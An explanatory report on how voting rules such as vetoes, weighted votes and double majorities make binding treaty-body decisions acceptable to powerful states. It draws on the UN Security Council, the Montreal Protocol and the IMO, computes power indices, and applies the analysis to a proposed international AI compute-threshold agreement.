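# Vetoes, double majorities and weighted votes: how decision rules make binding international decisions acceptable to powerful states

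## What a binding delegated decision is and why powerful states resist it

Most international rules bind a state only because it has agreed to them, for example by ratifying a treaty. Changes to a treaty usually need ratification too, and a state that does not ratify a change keeps its old obligations. Some treaties, however, set up a body, such as a council or a regular meeting of all the parties, with the power to change members' obligations. A *binding delegated decision* is a decision by such a body that binds member states without each of them ratifying it. The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions in this way. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, can bring forward the date by which everyone must stop making them.

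When powerful states have accepted such bodies, the voting rule has usually let them, or a group they belong to, block decisions. It is less clear that they accepted because of the voting rule. This question matters to proposals for an AI agreement led by the United States and China, which would have to change its limits as the technology changed and would need other states to see it as legitimate. *Legitimacy* here means that states or publics believe a body has the right to decide, and so follow its decisions without being forced or paid to.

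*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model). A limit like this, above which rules apply, is called a *compute threshold*. This one is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Suppose that three years into such an agreement, researchers have learned to get much more out of each operation, and a treaty body wants to lower the limit to 10^23. The treaty must specify how the new limit becomes binding on the United States, China, France or Brazil.

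### Ratification, opt-out and binding vote

The traditional method is for every state to ratify every change. Gallagher (1992), in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*, notes that lawyers commonly assert a customary rule against revising a treaty without the consent of all its parties, though many modern treaties let a large majority adopt an amendment. The amendment then typically binds only the states that ratify it. For instance, the 1997 amendment to the Montreal Protocol takes effect for a late-ratifying party ninety days after that party deposits its ratification, according to the University of Oregon's record of that year's decisions. Under this method, the AI agreement's threshold would be 10^23 for states that had ratified the change and 10^24 for the rest, possibly for years.

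The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, used to wait until a fixed share of parties, such as two thirds, had accepted an amendment, and it blames that requirement for long delays. It then adopted "tacit acceptance", under which an amendment enters into force on a set date unless enough parties object before then. The 1974 treaty on safety at sea, in the text on the legal database i-law, applies this rule to most of its technical annex, where an amendment binds every government except those that objected. Changes to the treaty's articles still bind only the governments that accept them.

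An *opt-out* is a state's right to declare, within a set time, that a decision will not bind it. The International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks, also have one. According to the South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries, states had until 19 July 2025 to reject the latest amendments or enter reservations; otherwise the amendments would bind them two months later. The United States rejected them on 18 July. By Policy Circle's count, eleven of the 196 parties did so. The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Organization adopted under a different article of its constitution, needs ratification instead.

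An opt-out is therefore fast, but it leaves some states unbound, which matters more for some subjects than for others. Eleven states opting out may do limited harm to a system for reporting outbreaks, but a lower compute threshold achieves very little if the one state that opts out owns a large share of the world's AI chips. Its rivals would then have a good reason to opt out too.

The third method is a vote that binds the minority. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can, by a two-thirds vote, tighten the schedule for chemicals the treaty already controls, and the treaty allows no reservations. As Gallagher points out, a state must comply even if it voted against the change. Under the treaty text in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, these decisions are "binding on all Parties" and normally take effect six months after the treaty's depositary circulates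 them. The adjustments of November 1992 took effect for all parties on the same date in September 1993, ten months after the vote, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

Gallagher found few parallels. She cites the rules for aircraft over the high seas under the 1944 civil aviation convention, and the European Atomic Energy Community's standards on radioactive contamination. Both are technical standards. A compute threshold looks like one too, since lowering it changes a number in an existing rule, but that number would also determine which companies may build the most capable AI systems.

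### What a binding vote costs a powerful state

Under a binding vote, other states can outvote a powerful state on its own security or industry. If 150 states each have one vote on the AI threshold, nearly all the votes belong to states where nobody trains models at that scale. Those states would gain from a lower limit and give up little, while a handful of others would have to end projects. The vote could also raise the limit, and a state that considered larger models dangerous would then have to watch a rival build them legally.

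The United States raised this objection in 1982 against the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under one clause, three quarters of the parties could eventually change the rules on seabed mining for everyone, and a state that disliked the change could escape it only by leaving the convention. President Reagan said that amending the treaty without every state's approval, which for the United States requires the Senate's consent, was "clearly incompatible with the United States process on treaties". Gallagher observes that negotiators did not seem to pay attention to the Montreal Protocol's clause five years later. One possible reason, which Gallagher does not offer, is that the two-thirds majority originally had to represent at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the biggest consumers were hard to outvote. Another is that the economic stakes were smaller.

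States may also resist bodies with much less power. The United States rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations in a joint statement from Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health and Human Services (HHS) Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., which objected to "unelected global actors" shaping American health policy. Kennedy and his department also claimed that the amended regulations would let the World Health Organization order lockdowns. *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) reports that experts said this was untrue. In *International Health Regulations amendments* (2025), a statement to the UK Parliament, a British health minister said that the organisation's recommendations are non-binding. A government may thus refuse to delegate because of what it fears, or says it fears, a body will become, even where it can opt out.

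In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) approved a draft "Net-Zero Framework", an amendment to the treaty on pollution from ships that would set a fuel standard and put a price on emissions. It would enter into force 16 months after adoption, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). Adoption requires two thirds of the parties voting, so the United States could be outvoted. The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework* reports that before the October 2025 session two American cabinet secretaries threatened sanctions, tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions against states that backed the plan. The session adjourned without a decision. A year later President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "There is no global government".

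The United States could have objected to the amendment and stayed outside it, as the treaty allows, but that would not have solved its problem. Most ships that carry American trade fly other flags, and their owners would have passed the price on.

Other opponents, including Saudi Arabia and Russia, insisted that any framework rest on consensus, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). After talks in September 2026, observers cited in The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) put support for a central pricing system at two thirds of states or more, but no vote tested that estimate. On 4 December the members deferred adoption for a second time. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) attributes the delay to a handful of countries, but the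 institute wants the framework adopted, and several other states had doubts about its design. The United States, which had no veto, used its economic weight outside the talks, though it is hard to say how much of the delay the threats caused.

### The voting rules

Blocking power is the ability of a state or group to prevent a decision, and treaties grant it in several ways. In the examples below, a body of five states, A to E, votes on whether to lower the AI threshold.

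A *veto* is one named state's right to stop a decision by voting against it. If A has a veto and votes no, the threshold stays at 10^24 even if B, C, D and E all vote yes.

A *special majority* is a required share of votes above one half, such as 70% or 85%. If the body needs four votes out of five, no state can block a decision alone, but any two can. The *blocking minority* is the smallest share of votes that stops a decision. In this example it is two votes out of five, and under an 85% rule it is just over 15%.

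In *weighted voting*, states hold different numbers of votes, according to the money they have paid in, the size of their economies or some other measure. Suppose state A holds 40 votes, four other states hold 15 each, and a decision needs 70. The other four have only 60 votes between them, so A can block a decision alone, although no clause gives it a veto. Without A, it takes three of the others to block one.

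A *double majority* requires a decision to win two separate counts. For example, A and B are rich, C, D and E are poor, and a decision needs a majority in each group. B can then defeat a proposal that the other four support, because one vote out of two is not a majority. The Montreal Protocol has used such a rule since its 1990 amendment. The text published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) requires a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the *Article 5 parties* and a majority of the other parties. Article 5 parties are the developing countries with later deadlines and financial support under the protocol.

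*Chamber voting* sorts members into groups by interest, and a majority of any one group can block a proposal. Let A, B and C be the states that make AI chips and D and E the states that only buy them. If A and B vote no, the proposal fails. Chamber voting differs from a double majority when a group ties. If D votes yes and E votes no, the buyers do not block the proposal under chamber voting, but under a double majority their group would have failed to approve it.

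*Consensus* means adopting a decision without a vote because no member formally objects. The chair reads out the new threshold, and it is adopted if nobody objects. Under the rules, E can block the decision as easily as A can, though a small state may find it hard to be the only one objecting.

Some treaties also reserve seats on a small council for particular states or groups. A reserved seat guarantees the right to speak and vote, but its holder can block decisions only if the council's voting rule allows it.

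### Blocking power against capacity to act

Every veto that a treaty adds makes decisions harder to reach. *Capacity to act* measures this as the share of all possible yes/no voting patterns that would adopt a decision. Five states can vote in 32 patterns. With a simple majority and no vetoes, 16 of them adopt the decision. The table shows how capacity to act falls as the treaty gives vetoes to more of the five states while still requiring three yes votes.

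| States with a veto | Patterns that adopt the decision (of 32) | Capacity to act | Patterns in which a given state without a veto votes no and loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 50% | 5 |
| 1 | 11 | 34% | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 22% | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 13% | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 6% | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3% | none left |

The last column shows that even a state without a veto becomes safer from unwelcome decisions as others acquire one, because fewer decisions pass. The third column shows that the body adopts a decision in 22% of patterns with two vetoes, the number a US–China agreement would probably start from, and in 3% with five. The count treats every pattern as equally likely, which is unrealistic because allies vote together and negotiators rarely call a vote they expect to lose. Even so, the more states that can block, the safer each one is and the less the body can decide. Gallagher makes the same complaint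 about consensus, which in her view has produced "least-common denominator results" in environmental law.

### Outside options and the status quo

How much blocking power a state can get depends partly on its *outside option*, meaning what it can do if it stays out of an agreement or leaves it. A state with its own chips, laboratories and intelligence services could continue developing AI alone, so it can refuse to join unless the treaty gives it a veto. A state with none of these may prefer a rule it cannot block to no rule, since without the rule others will build the dangerous systems anyway. It then accepts the rule for lack of alternatives, which is a weaker form of acceptance than believing that the body has a right to decide.

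A state's outside option also depends on how others respond if it leaves. Leaving an AI agreement would look attractive to the United States if China stayed bound, but if China left in response, the United States would be back in the race it had joined the agreement to avoid. A treaty can deliberately worsen the outside option, as the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade with non-parties.

A veto protects the status quo, which is harmless only as long as the status quo stays safe. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make models trained with a fixed number of FLOP more capable over time. Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP and that the computation needed for a given capability halves every year. After three years, a run at the limit would achieve what had taken 8 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, and the body would have to cut the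 limit to about 1.25 × 10^23 to keep it as strict as it was. A single veto could block that cut, leaving the rule eight times looser in effect even though no one had voted to loosen it.

The same veto would favour caution if the proposal were to raise the limit, or if the treaty lowered the limit every year unless the members voted to hold it. A state negotiating over a veto therefore has to consider what happens when the body makes no decision.

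## How to measure what a voting rule gives a state

A state's share of the votes in a body can be a badly misleading measure of its influence. From 1958 to 1972 the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, gave France, Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg held almost 6% of the votes, but its vote could never change an outcome, as Felsenthal and Machover (2003) point out in *A Priori Voting Power*. It would have mattered only if the other states' yes votes had totalled exactly 11, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes. Luxembourg's influence rose when the Community enlarged in 1973, even though its share of the votes fell to 3.4%.

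The mismatch also occurs with larger shares. After the Greek election of June 2012, SYRIZA held almost 24% of the seats in parliament. Koki and Leonardos (2018), in *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012*, calculated that it had the same voting power as PASOK, which had won 14 percentage points less of the vote.

### Winning coalitions and critical members

A *winning coalition* is a set of states, allied or not, whose yes votes are enough to adopt a decision. A member is *critical* if the decision would fail if that state voted no instead. In the 1958 Council, France, Germany and Italy together had exactly the 12 votes needed, so each of them was critical. If Belgium and the Netherlands also voted yes, the total was 16 and none of the five was critical, because any four of them had at least 12.

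Most measures of voting power come from counting the winning coalitions in which a state is critical, meaning that the coalition would lose without its vote. Let n be the number of members, W the number of winning coalitions, and c the number in which a given state is critical. There are 2^n possible coalitions, including the one in which nobody votes yes.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
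| Absolute Banzhaf index | c / 2^(n−1) | The chance that the state's vote decides the outcome, if every other state is equally likely to vote yes or no |
| Normalised Banzhaf index | c / (the sum of c for all members) | The state's share of all the critical positions in the body |
| Power to prevent action | c / W | Of the coalitions that would adopt a decision, the share that the state could defeat by switching to no |
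| Power to initiate action | c / (2^n − W) | Of the coalitions that fall short, the share that the state could turn into winning ones by switching to yes |
| Capacity to act | W / 2^n | The share of all voting patterns that adopt a decision |

The same c appears in the formulas for preventing and initiating action because each winning coalition in which a state is critical corresponds to exactly one losing coalition, which has the same members except that state.

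The Banzhaf index is named after John Banzhaf, an American jurist who devised it in 1965, although L. S. Penrose had published the idea in 1946. The three measures at the bottom of the table come from Coleman's *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968). In the 1958 Council, 14 of the 64 possible coalitions could win, which gave it a capacity to act of 22%. The measures for each state were as follows.

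| State | Share of votes | Critical in | Absolute Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 23.5% | 10 | 31% | 23.8% | 71% | 20% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 11.8% | 6 | 19% | 14.3% | 43% | 12% |
| Luxembourg | 5.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Apart from Luxembourg's zero, the normalised index is fairly close to the share of votes. The last two columns are more informative. France could have blocked 71% of the coalitions that would have adopted a decision, but its support would have been enough to carry only 20% of those that fell short. Felsenthal and Machover show that the absolute index is an average of these two figures (the harmonic mean), so it combines two abilities that a state may value very differently. As Koki and Leonardos note, the distinction matters only where a decision needs more than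 a simple majority, because under a simple majority blocking a decision is as easy as carrying one.

### The Security Council, step by step

A substantive resolution of the United Nations Security Council needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Rushdi and Rushdi (2023), in *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems*, analyze the rule assuming that every member votes yes or no. In practice a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, so the figures below understate how often the Council can act.

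If no member abstains, the Security Council's veto is an extreme case of weighted voting, because a weighted vote with no separate veto gives the same results. Each permanent member would have 7 votes and each elected member 1, for a total of 45, and a resolution would need 39. The five permanent members have 35 votes together, so they need four elected members to reach 39. If one permanent member votes no, the other fourteen members have at most 38 votes (28 + 10), and the resolution fails.

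Every winning coalition must contain all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones. Of the 1,024 possible sets of elected members, 176 have fewer than four members (1 + 10 + 45 + 120), which leaves 848 that are large enough. The Council thus has 848 winning coalitions out of 32,768 possible ones, so its capacity to act is 2.6%.

A permanent member is critical in all 848 winning coalitions. An elected member is critical only when exactly three of the other nine elected members vote yes, because with fewer the resolution fails whatever that member does, and with more it passes. Three members can be chosen from nine in 84 ways, so each elected member is critical 84 times. The critical positions total 5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080, which is the denominator for the normalised index.

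| Measure | Permanent member | Elected member |
|---|---|---|
| Winning coalitions in which it is critical | 848 | 84 |
| Absolute Banzhaf index | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| Normalised Banzhaf index | 16.7% | 1.65% |
| Power to prevent action | 100% | 9.9% |
| Power to initiate action | 2.7% | 0.26% |

The ten elected members together have 840 critical positions, slightly fewer than a single permanent member has. Coleman judged that the rules had left the Council "nearly immobilized originally" and that its later enlargement further reduced its power to act. The same count supports his judgment, though the change was small. The original Council had six elected members and needed seven votes, so 57 of its 2,048 coalitions (2.8%) could win.

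### What a great power buys with a veto

The power to prevent action, which is the share of possible decisions a state could have stopped, best describes what a great power gains from a veto. It is 100% for a permanent member of the Security Council and about 10% for an elected member. The veto does little to help a permanent member get its own proposals adopted, because four other states have one too. For a state that joins mainly to constrain a rival, the more relevant measure is the power to initiate, which is under 3% even for permanent members.

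The Banzhaf indices can fail to reflect a veto. Suppose three states have one vote each. Under simple majority, four of the eight coalitions win, and each state is critical in two of them. Under unanimity, only one coalition wins, and all three states are critical in it. Each state's normalised index is one third under both rules, while its absolute index falls from 50% under majority to 25% under unanimity, even though unanimity gives every state a veto. Felsenthal and Machover, who use this example, conclude that each voter is twice as powerful under majority rule. That is right if power means influence over both passing and blocking decisions. A government that cares mostly about not being outvoted would still choose unanimity, which raises its power to prevent action from 50% to 100% and cuts its power to initiate action from 50% to 14%.

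The same effect occurs in real institutions such as the International Monetary Fund. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, finds that for decisions needing 85% of the votes, the United States and Japan both have a normalised index of 2.90%, although only the United States has enough votes to block a decision alone.

One weakness of the power to prevent action is that it is calculated for one state at a time, so it understates how well protected a state with reliable partners is. Felsenthal and Machover warn against adding up the indices of allies, since the formulas assume that members vote independently. In the Security Council, seven elected members who always vote together can stop any resolution, because only three other elected members remain and a resolution needs at least four elected members' votes. Their joint power to prevent action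 is 100%, while their individual figures of 9.9% add up to only 69%. The joint figure is 68% for a group of five and 33% for a group of three.

### Which coalitions are likely?

These figures, like the earlier count for a body of five states, treat every coalition as equally likely, as if each government tossed a coin to decide its vote. If Britain always voted with the United States, its veto would only block resolutions that the American veto already blocked, but Britain's power to prevent action would still be 100% by this measure.

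The *Shapley–Shubik index* assumes instead that states declare their support for a proposal one after another, in random order. A state's index is the share of all possible orders in which its support turns a losing coalition into a winning one. It equals the sum of (s − 1)!(n − s)!/n! over all winning coalitions in which the state is critical, where s is the number of members in the coalition and n is the number of states. In the Security Council, the index is about 19.6% for a permanent member and 0.19% for an elected one. A permanent member has about ten times the power of an elected member on the Banzhaf index and about a hundred times on the Shapley–Shubik index. Koki and Leonardos note that the two indices always rank the members of a weighted majority vote in the same order, so they differ in the size of the gaps.

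The two indices disagree because they rest on different assumptions about what is equally likely. Under the Banzhaf index, every pattern of votes is equally likely. Most patterns are close to an even split, so seven or eight yes votes out of fifteen are common and fourteen are very rare. The Shapley–Shubik formula is equivalent to assuming that every number of yes votes is equally likely, so fourteen comes up as often as seven. This makes broad agreement much more common and raises the Council's capacity to act from 2.6% to about 16%. An elected member's power to prevent action falls from 9.9% to about 0.6%, because a resolution with broad support rarely depends on one such vote. A permanent member's power to prevent action stays at 100%, because every winning coalition needs its vote, however likely each coalition is. This is the only figure in the Security Council table that does not depend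 on an assumption about how states vote.

The gap between the indices can be larger still in bodies with one big member and many small ones. Petróczy gives the case of a voter with 20% of the votes under a 50% threshold, where the other voters share the remaining 80% equally. The large voter's normalised Banzhaf index is 48% with 50 small voters and 98% with 200, while its Shapley–Shubik index stays near 25%. The Banzhaf index is based on voters choosing yes or no by coin toss. When many small voters do this, their votes split almost evenly and the large voter nearly always decides the outcome. The Shapley–Shubik index is based on voters joining a coalition in random order. The large voter is then decisive only if it joins when the coalition has between 30% and 50% of the votes, which happens about a quarter of the time.

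The choice between the indices depends partly on what "power" means. Felsenthal and Machover treat the Banzhaf approach as a measure of influence over whether a proposal passes, and the Shapley–Shubik index as an estimate of a voter's share of a prize that the winners divide among themselves. Coleman objected to the second idea because most collective decisions have consequences of their own, which the winning side cannot share out as it likes. His objection applies fully to a binding decision, which applies to the states that voted against it as well as those that voted for it. The idea of a prize is more relevant when someone is paying for votes. Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, describe an outsider who must buy enough votes to get a decision adopted. The outsider must pay every state with a veto, while the other states can undercut one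 another, and the Shapley–Shubik index is then a reasonable guide to what each vote is worth.

Abizadeh and Vetta also tested the indices against five conditions that they think any measure of power should meet when some voters have vetoes. The Banzhaf measure failed four and the Shapley–Shubik index failed two. One condition is that a state with a veto in a winning coalition of nine should score at least a ninth of what a dictator would, because the nine can decide anything together and that state should have at least an average share of their joint power. A permanent member of the Security Council scores 5.2% on the absolute Banzhaf index, where a dictator scores 100%, which is well short of a ninth. Only a measure that Abizadeh and Vetta had devised themselves passed all five tests, which is a reason for some caution about the choice of tests. Still, the Banzhaf result fits the example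 of unanimity among three states, where gaining a veto halved each state's score.

### What the formulas leave out

Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, object that power indices either ignore what governments want or include it in ways that give unstable results. A government with extreme views seldom casts the deciding vote in an ordinary majority, since the others can usually agree without it, while a moderate government often does. Yet if their votes have equal weight, both have the same index. Where governments have a veto, the advantage can shift to the one that wants the least change, because the others can pass only what it will accept.

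Their other objection is that no index accounts for who sets the agenda. In the European Union, the Commission drafts proposals and governments vote on them, often after rounds of amendment with the European Parliament. A state that could decide which proposals reached a vote would have a great deal of influence even without a vote.

The indices also leave out money and threats. At the International Maritime Organization the United States has one vote, and so the same index as the smallest member, even though it put pressure on supporters of the shipping framework. Felsenthal and Machover accept that a state with more political clout will have more actual influence than another with the same number of votes, but in their view the indices measure only the power that comes from the rule itself. They compare equal voting power to equality before the law, which is not meant to make people equally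 successful.

The usual reply to all these objections is that the indices assess rules and do not forecast votes. Coleman likewise described his analysis as useful for making predictions but not enough to support them on its own. Felsenthal and Machover add that ignoring current preferences makes sense over the long term, because nobody knows which issues a body will face in twenty years or which side each state will take. On agenda setting, they argue that long negotiations work like a series of informal polls, in which everybody knows what would happen in a formal vote.

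Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) replied in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* that if all possible "states of the world" count as equally likely, the results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. The Security Council figures support this, since counting patterns of votes and counting numbers of yes votes gave very different answers for the elected members. Felsenthal and Machover defend equal likelihood as safe where there is a finite list of clearly distinct possibilities, such as the 32,768 voting patterns in the Council. Their defence works best when a state knows nothing about how the others will vote, and is weaker when a state joins a body with a known rival. If two states with vetoes always voted on opposite sides, the body could never adopt anything, however high its calculated capacity to act.

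## The Security Council veto

On 30 October 2026 the Security Council voted on two rival draft resolutions on Western Sahara and adopted neither. The United States and Russia, both permanent members, voted on opposite sides each time. Morocco annexed the territory in 1975, and the Polisario Front, an independence movement, wants a referendum there. According to *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026), the American draft would have backed autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty and ended the UN's 35-year-old peacekeeping mission in April 2027. The Russian draft would have extended the mission for a year.

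The American draft won eleven votes, with three abstentions and Russia against. The Russian draft won three votes, with eleven abstentions and the United States against. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a substantive resolution needs at least nine votes in favor and no permanent member voting against. Russia's vote was a veto because the American draft would otherwise have passed, whereas the Russian draft would have failed even without the American vote against it.

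### How a vote works under Article 27

Article 27 of the UN Charter, in *Chapter V*, gives each of the Security Council's fifteen members one vote. Decisions on anything except procedure need nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members" (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). By the convention in the UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015), a permanent member's "no" counts as a veto only if the draft had enough votes to pass. The American draft had two votes more than it needed, so Russia's vote alone stopped it. The Russian draft was six votes short and would have failed whatever the United States did. Newspapers do not always follow this convention. Dawn's *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war* refers to a draft that had won only four votes.

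Since 1946 the Council has allowed resolutions to pass when permanent members abstain, although "concurring votes", read literally, would require all five to vote yes. The International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. SCProcedure, a website that updates a standard handbook on the Council, gives the example of resolution 2504 of 2020, which passed with one permanent member voting in favour and the other four abstaining. A permanent member can therefore let through a decision that it does not want to support publicly.

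Procedural decisions, such as what to put on the agenda, need the votes of any nine members, and no one can veto them. If members disagree about whether a question is procedural, a permanent member can use what diplomats call the double veto, first vetoing the decision to treat the question as procedural and then vetoing the proposal itself.

Article 27 also limits the veto by requiring a party to a dispute, even a permanent member, to abstain from decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, which deals with the peaceful settlement of disputes. It may vote on decisions under Chapter VII, which deals with sanctions and force. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, describes how this duty to abstain fell out of use. Members observed it eight times between 1946 and 1951, while one scholar counted 16 breaches between 1952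 and 1990. Since 1960 compliance has been extremely rare. Russia voted in 2014 against a draft that rejected its planned referendum in Crimea, and in 2022 against one that deplored its invasion of Ukraine.

Whether the duty covered those votes is arguable, because the Charter does not define a party to a dispute and draft resolutions often do not make clear which chapter they fall under. The Council could settle both points in a resolution, but the permanent members have little reason to support one.

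### Binding decisions and the price of acceptance

Article 25 of the UN Charter requires all members to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. Chapter VII lets the Council determine that there is a threat to peace and respond with sanctions or armed force. One resolution can thus oblige 193 states to stop trading with a country, without needing approval from any of their parliaments. Without the veto, the ten elected members could supply the nine votes needed to impose an embargo on the United States, or order it to join one, even if all five permanent members voted against.

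In the General Assembly the same five states have one vote each and no veto. They can accept this because the Assembly can only recommend measures on peace and security. The contrast suggests that they cared less about being outvoted than about being bound.

The veto rule also removed most states' right to block decisions. In the Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any member could stop a decision, and the great powers presented their new rule as an improvement on the resulting gridlock. Many smaller states accepted that argument but were less happy that five named states kept the right to block.

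Article 108 of the Charter protects that arrangement. An amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly's members, currently 129 states, and then ratification by two thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Once in force, it binds every member, so Brazil or Nigeria could be bound by an amendment it had opposed, but the United States could not. Each permanent member can therefore keep its veto, and stop other states from gaining one, by not ratifying the change.

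The Council has been enlarged only once, from eleven to fifteen members, after an Assembly vote in December 1963. Of the permanent members, only China, then represented by the government in Taipei, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained, yet all five had ratified the change by August 1965. This suggests that a large majority in the Assembly could make it awkward for a permanent member to refuse ratification, at least when the change left the veto alone.

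### Yalta and San Francisco

The great powers drafted most of the Charter at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington in the autumn of 1944, but they could not agree on voting. The Soviet Union wanted a veto in every case, including when a permanent member was a party to the dispute. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the matter at Yalta in February 1945. Under the "Yalta formula", a permanent member could always veto enforcement, but it had to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes and had no veto on procedure.

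Fifty states met at San Francisco from April to June 1945 to finish the Charter, and many of them objected to the great powers' special status. Some thought the veto violated the equality of states. Others argued that naming the permanent members in the Charter would make it hard for the UN to adapt as power shifted, which remains a common complaint. Australia's foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, led an attempt to remove the veto from all decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes. He argued that a proposal to mediate or investigate imposes little on a great power, so great powers should not need a veto to protect themselves.

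In May the smaller states sent the sponsoring governments (China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) 23 written questions about how the formula would work. The four governments replied on 7 June with a joint statement, which France supported. They argued that even an investigation could start a chain of events that ended in enforcement, so the veto had to apply from an early stage. They said the permanent members could not be expected to take on the duty to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred" (quoted by Security Council Report). They also pointed out that the five could not act alone. Decisions then needed seven votes out of eleven, so any five of the six elected members could together block a decision.

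This last argument is correct but weak, because five elected members had to agree to block a decision, while a permanent member could block one alone. The statement did contain one substantive concession, a promise that no single member could prevent discussion of a dispute. The Soviet delegation had insisted that the veto covered even discussion, but Stalin gave this up in early June after the American envoy Harry Hopkins raised it with him in Moscow.

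Evatt's amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions, and the committee then approved the Yalta formula by 30 to 2, again with 15 abstentions. Before the vote, Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told the objectors that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but that they would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his own copy of the draft. The smaller states that abstained seem to have accepted the veto because the great powers would not join an organisation without one.

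They did get some things in return, mostly outside the Council:

- The Assembly may discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter (Article 10).
- A state that is not on the Council may take part in decisions about the use of its own troops (Article 44), as Canada had asked.
- States may defend one another against attack without waiting for the Council (Article 51), which mattered most to the Latin American delegations.
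- The members may hold a conference to review the Charter (Article 109), although any change it proposes still needs ratification by all five permanent members.

The conference also recorded an understanding that a state could withdraw if an amendment altered its obligations without its agreement, but none of this changed the veto. In July the United States Senate, which had kept the country out of the League, approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

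### The Baruch Plan

Within a year the United States asked for an exception to the rule it had just defended. The Assembly had set up an Atomic Energy Commission of the eleven Council members and Canada. On 14 June 1946 the American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed to the commission that an international authority own or manage all the dangerous stages of atomic energy and inspect the rest. Once the controls worked, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had. States that broke the rules would face punishment. The veto would remain for everything else, but there should be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

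Baruch had added this clause himself. An earlier American plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, relied on warning instead of punishment. If a state seized the international plants on its territory, the others would know at once and have time to respond. Dean Acheson, who had overseen that report as under-secretary of state, later wrote that promising certain punishment added nothing to a treaty and was almost sure to prevent Soviet acceptance. Punishing a great power would probably mean war, and a voting rule cannot determine whether other states are willing to fight one.

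On 19 June Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union by proposing a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing ones within three months. He rejected any change to the unanimity of the permanent members. On 30 December the Commission approved a report that followed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution endorsing the plan.

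Historians disagree about why the plan failed. One explanation is the clause removing the veto on punishment, which would have let a body where the Soviet Union was heavily outnumbered punish it. The Soviet Union would also have been heavily outnumbered in the authority that was to own its reactors and mines, so restoring the veto on punishment would have removed only part of its objection. A second explanation is that the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. Gromyko's proposal reversed this order. A third view is that neither government was likely to agree on any terms. Stalin had ordered an all-out programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor began working five days before the Commission's vote. The United States was testing bombs in the Pacific while the talks went on.

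The record fits the second and third explanations at least as well as the first. In December 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted that the veto would not apply to the daily work of the control bodies, but the talks still failed. The clause on punishment probably made a refusal certain, but dropping it alone would not have produced an agreement.

### Who uses the veto, and on what

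The totals below come from SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), which runs to 7 April 2026. They leave out two vetoes cast in private on the choice of a Secretary-General.

| Permanent member | All vetoes | On applications for UN membership | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 156 | 51 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
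| China | 22 | 2 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 320 | 60 | 88 |

Russia and China vetoed another draft in September 2026, and Russia vetoed one more in October, which brings the total to at least 323. About a third of the Soviet and Russian vetoes blocked new members, mostly in the early Cold War, when the Soviet Union thought the Assembly was already too friendly to the West. The United States cast its first veto only in 1970, after decolonisation had changed the Assembly's majority. Since then it has used the veto more than any other member, according to Security Council Report. China has cast all its vetoes since 2007 alongside Russia.

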